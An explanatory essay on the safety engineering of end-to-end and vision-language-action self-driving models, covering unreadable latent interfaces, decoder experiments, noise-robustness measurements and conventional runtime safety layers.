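Engineers can trace a crash in the stopped-car example back from the brakes to the object detector because the components exchange signals that people can interpret. The detector sends a distance to the tracker, which sends one to the planner, and an engineer can compare each with the true distance. Many newer driving automation systems have no such signals between the camera and the steering. Czarnecki and Kuwajima concede that their backward derivation does not work for systems that consist mainly of neural networks.

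### The condition for working backwards

A requirement such as "the stopped car may be missing in at most 18 frames" only makes sense for a signal that shows whether the car is there. The planner must also not receive other signals that cannot be read. If it received an unreadable signal along with the distance, a correct distance would no longer guarantee braking, and an engineer could no longer infer from an interruption in braking that the detector had missed something.

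Current designs differ in how far they meet this condition:

| Architecture | What passes between the parts | Where backward reasoning stops |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner with a learned detector | Distances, speeds, lists of objects | At the detector |
| Neural networks joined by differentiable classical algorithms | The same kinds of values | At each neural network |
| "Modular" end-to-end network | Latent representations | At the planned trajectory |
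| Vision-language-action model | Latent representations and generated text | At the planned trajectory |

An algorithm is differentiable if a computer can work out how a small change in its input changes its output. The planner's braking formula is differentiable. With 112.5 metres left at 15 m/s, one extra metre lowers the required braking by about 0.009 m/s². Developers can therefore train the detector on how well the car drives and still keep a formula that engineers can read. Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider their derivation applicable to such systems. However, training on driving quality alone could teach the detector to report distances that are too short, because the car then brakes earlier. Developers would also have to train it on true distances to keep the signal's meaning.

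Some end-to-end networks have separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, but these modules mainly exchange latent representations, which are lists of numbers whose meaning emerges in training. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, usually generates text about the scene and what to do, and outputs a trajectory, a series of positions for the next few seconds.

Engineers can still trace the vehicle's behaviour back one step, to the trajectory, because the trajectory is readable. A trajectory that runs into the stopped car is an error, and a hazardous error pattern could specify how many such trajectories in a row cause a crash. But the resulting requirement applies to the entire network, and engineers cannot divide it among the modules. Suppliers therefore cannot test their parts against separate limits, and engineers must measure the whole network again after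 any module is retrained.

Hazardous behaviour patterns remain valid in principle for every architecture because they describe only the vehicle's motion. However, the limit of 19 interrupted steps assumes that the car brakes as hard as necessary in all the other steps. The conventional planner's formula ensures this, but a learned driver might brake in every step and still brake too weakly. Engineers would have to count the steps with weak braking towards the limit too, or derive a new limit. They can find out how often the pattern occurs only through black-box testing.

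### What is on the road in 2026

Tesla relies on a single end-to-end network. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, argued in October 2025 that separating perception, prediction and planning makes a system cumbersome and limits it, according to wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). In early 2026 he said that Tesla's robotaxis were operating in Austin without a safety driver (*Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, 2026). *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) names Wayve as another company deploying learned end-to-end models on public streets.

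Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that exchange latent representations but also output readable signals, namely objects, their attributes and parts of a road map. Because the planner also receives latent signals, the readable signals do not cover all of its inputs, and a backward derivation through the planner would fail. Waymo uses the readable signals to check the driving while the car is under way, and a separate layer checks the planned trajectories.

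NVIDIA supplies the Mercedes-Benz CLA with an end-to-end system that handles the core driving and a "classical safety stack" that runs in parallel. NVIDIA expected this level 2 system to reach US roads by the end of 2026. eeNews Europe's *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA launch autonomous S-Class* reports the same pairing in level 4 software for future robotaxi services.

The companies disagree about whether an end-to-end network is safe enough without such additions. In an interview published in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, said the company had found that such networks alone were not safe enough for an operation of its size. He gave no figures for the comparison. The article points out that the safety standards Waymo advocates also favour a company with a long head start.

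### Decoding the latent signal

Engineers can partly read the latent representation by training a decoder, a small additional network that turns it into a list of objects. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that because decoding is incomplete, engineers cannot fully model how information flows between the modules. Recent experiments support this argument. A decoded list can include an obstacle that hardly affects the trajectory and omit something that the trajectory depends on.

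*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA. The study simulated approaches to a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead and paired each scene with a matching one without the obstacle. A simple decoder distinguished the two versions almost perfectly, scoring 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, yet 58.1 per cent of the planned trajectories ran into the obstacle.

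The car might still have avoided the obstacle by replanning as it came closer, so the team placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in simulations reconstructed from 24 real scenes and let the model drive. Frontal collisions occurred in about four in five runs with the stationary vehicle, up from about one in four without it. At the relevant moments, braking at 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² would have stopped the car in time.

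The planned speed depended mainly on the car's own recent motion. In recordings of real driving, removing this input changed the planned motion along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. A decoded list of objects omits this influence. An engineer counting missed detections in the list would find almost none and judge the approach safe, although the car was about to crash. The obstacles were all synthetic, so the collision rates are not estimates for real roads, but a few cases are enough to refute the claim that a decoded obstacle leads to braking.

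The text these models generate is no better as an interface. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle sideways, the share of texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 per cent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues edited the texts of four models directly and found that reversing their meaning moved the trajectories much less than blanking the cameras did. In the *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests, texts that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration led to nearly identical trajectories, as long as the model also had camera images or the car's recent motion.

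Predictions can be misleading too. *ForeDrive* (2026) describes a planner that receives latent predictions for several future moments. Shuffling their order left the planner's benchmark score unchanged at 89.4, so it apparently does not use them as a sequence of events, although an engineer who decoded them would naturally read them that way.

In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for objects that affect the car's plan but should not. They audited SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner with a separate latent vector for each detected object, by deleting one vector at a time and measuring how far the plan moved. They compared each change with a physical estimate of whether the object could matter, based on its position relative to the car's path and the time to a collision. On average, relevant road users moved the plan 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones, but in some frames an object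 well off the path moved it as much as a real obstacle.

Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the standard error measures by less than 0.1 metres, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The audit takes its physical estimate from the planner's detections, so it cannot include an object that the system missed. It would also probably classify a school bus stopped in the oncoming lane as irrelevant because the bus is not in the car's path, even though the law may require the car to stop for it.

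Developers can instead build the planner so that its decisions must pass through readable concepts. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2024) reports a trial of this approach on a real car, using a network called CW-Net. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a test in which the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, even after the team had removed the cone. CW-Net's display showed "Approaching Stopped Vehicle", but there was no such vehicle. The team could then understand the behaviour and fix it.

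This comes closer to a readable interface, but a label such as "Close to Cyclist" gives no distance, and the step from the labels to the trajectory is still learned. An engineer therefore cannot calculate how many frames a label may be wrong for before the car crashes. Researchers also test individual concepts by suppressing them, as in *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026). Such a test can show that a concept affects the driving, but a backward derivation also needs proof that nothing else affects it.

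### Noise limits for a vision-language-action model

Engineers who cannot read a network's internal signals can still measure how its output deteriorates when its input does. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) did this in *When and How Severely* for Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, where they both work. They altered the images in 1,996 recorded clips of real driving in eight ways: darkening, brightening, two densities of artificial fog and four strengths of random noise. For each of the 15,968 combinations of clip and alteration, the model produced a trajectory of 64 points and a short explanation, such as that it was slowing down because the vehicle ahead was braking.

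The noise strength, σ, is the standard deviation of the random change to each pixel, presumably on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The tested values were 10, 30, 50 and 70. A scenario's threshold is the highest value at which the average trajectory error stays less than 15 per cent above the error with clean images. For all clips together, the threshold is 50.

To assess severity, they took the 5,443 cases in which the altered images also changed the explanation and measured how far each trajectory had moved from the one for the clean images. A statistical model sorted the results into six bands. The mildest band averages 5.3 metres, and the two they call high-severity average 76 and 124 metres. These figures combine the shifts of all 64 points on each trajectory, so they do not mean that the car ends up 124 metres from where it should be.

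The last column of the table below gives the high-severity cases as a share of all tests of the scenario, including tests in which the explanation stayed the same.

| Scenario | Clips | Threshold σ | High-severity share of changed cases | Share of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 3.3% | 1.2% |
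| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 8.8% | 3.1% |
| Nudging right | 7 | 30 | 13.6% | 5.4% |

The scenarios that tolerate the most noise do not have the lowest rates of severe outcomes. Stop-signal scenarios tolerate more noise than lane-keeping scenarios, but their share of high-severity cases is about four times as large. Priyadershi and Frtunikj attribute this to the contrast of traffic lights, which remain visible in heavy noise. Errors are therefore rare, but each one can mean that the vehicle drives on instead of stopping. They conclude that a developer needs both a noise threshold and a severity rate for every scenario.

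The last column supports the finding but only part of the explanation for it. The altered images changed the model's explanation in 36 per cent of tests at intersections and 26 per cent in lane keeping, so disturbances were not rarer at intersections.

The thresholds are also less certain than they appear in the table. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj repeated the calculation with randomly resampled clips, stop signals reached a threshold of 70 in only 56 per cent of the repetitions, and intersections in 58 per cent. The 15 per cent rule also allows a larger increase in error where the model was already inaccurate. With clean images, the average error was 2.47 metres at stop signals and 1.31 metres in lane keeping, so the rule permits increases of 37 and 20 centimetres. This may partly explain why the thresholds differ.

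The severity figures are based on displacement, not collisions. A two-metre shift sideways into oncoming traffic counts no more than a two-metre shift along the lane, so the low rate for lane keeping may understate the danger. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that displacement is only a proxy and treat the analysis as exploratory.

A hazardous error pattern derived from a crash contains every error sequence that can cause that crash. The noise threshold is instead derived from a disturbance and limits an average. An acceptable average can include a few trajectories that hit another vehicle, so staying below the threshold does not rule out any crash. The tests also scored single trajectories, so they did not measure how errors build up while the car drives. Developers could use the thresholds to choose conditions for further tests, but they would still need to know how often each level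 of noise occurs on the road and how often it leads to a collision.

When the explanation changed, the trajectory moved 5.3 times as far on average. This is compatible with the experiments in which editing the explanation had little effect, because noise in the images can change the explanation and the trajectory independently. A changed explanation could therefore serve as a warning sign even if it does not influence the driving. But Priyadershi and Frtunikj detected changes by comparing each explanation with the one for clean images, which a car on the road does not have.

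### A conventional layer beside the learned driver

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that the public evidence for end-to-end systems consists mainly of benchmark results and that practical systems will probably need run-time checks. Developers can leave the learned driver's internal signals unreadable and add a conventional layer with readable inputs, such as the monitor and basic controller in the RSS design. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces this idea to the earlier Simplex architecture.

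Researchers have built such layers in several ways. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026), five rules each limit one of the car's controls, and the most important rule checks the network's planned path for obstacles. *Mosaic* (2026) combines a learned planner with a rule-based one and applies the same check to both trajectories. If neither passes, the car makes an emergency stop.

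Backward reasoning works again for a layer of this kind. Suppose the layer orders full braking at 8 m/s² as soon as avoiding the stopped car would require 4 m/s². At 15 m/s, this happens 28.1 metres from the stopped car. Full braking takes 14.1 metres, so the automated car can travel another 14 metres, or 0.94 seconds, before it must start braking. At ten frames a second and with no brake delay, the layer's detector can miss at most nine frames in a row from the 28.1-metre point.

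The calculation cautiously assumes that the learned driver keeps driving at 15 m/s, so it needs no model of that driver. If the layer intervened at 2 m/s² instead, it could tolerate 28 missed frames but would interfere more often with normal driving. The margin shrinks at lower speeds. At 8 m/s it is half a second, or five frames, and less if the learned driver accelerates.

To do any of this, the layer needs its own perception to locate the stopped car. One option is to decode the position from the learned driver's latent representation. Cercola and colleagues tried something similar by adding a stopping constraint to trajectory generation. At sites the decoder had not been trained on, the constraint reduced the share of trajectories that hit the obstacle from 65.0 per cent to 6.0 per cent when it used the exact position, to 11.7 per cent with positions from a decoder that preserved the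 image's layout, and to 28.6 per cent with positions from a simple decoder.

Decoding is less problematic here than in a backward derivation because the decoder only has to describe the road correctly, not show what the planner used. Engineers can also measure its errors as they would for any detector. But the decoder did not transfer to a second simulator with different graphics. Even after refitting, it distinguished vehicles from empty road more easily than stopped vehicles from moving ones. It also shares its cameras and much of its network with the learned driver, so one cause can disable both.

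Giving the layer its own sensor and detector reduces this problem but brings back an AI-based component whose errors engineers have to measure. The detector has a narrower task and a readable output, so engineers can apply a hazardous error pattern to it. In effect, they build a small modular system next to the end-to-end one.

Developers also need to know how often the layer and the learned driver fail together. Multiplying their separate failure rates would underestimate the risk if the same fog can disable both, as with a camera that backs up a lidar.

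The layer itself is not always conventional. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's independent validation layer as AI-based, although the layer checks trajectories against fixed physical limits and traffic laws. A backward derivation could cover the fixed limits if their inputs are readable, but not the learned parts. Checking traffic laws extends the protection beyond collisions, since a layer that only brakes for obstacles would let a car drive past a stopped school bus.

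A safety layer that works well can also hide the learned planner's weaknesses. In one test with CW-Net, the car detected a cyclist and stopped. The display suggested that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist, and the safety driver became more careful. According to Tomov, later analysis showed that a safety backup system had done the braking. Developers who count only collisions would record this drive as a success for the planner. If they log every intervention, they can estimate how often the planner fails and in which conditions the car depends on the safety layer alone.
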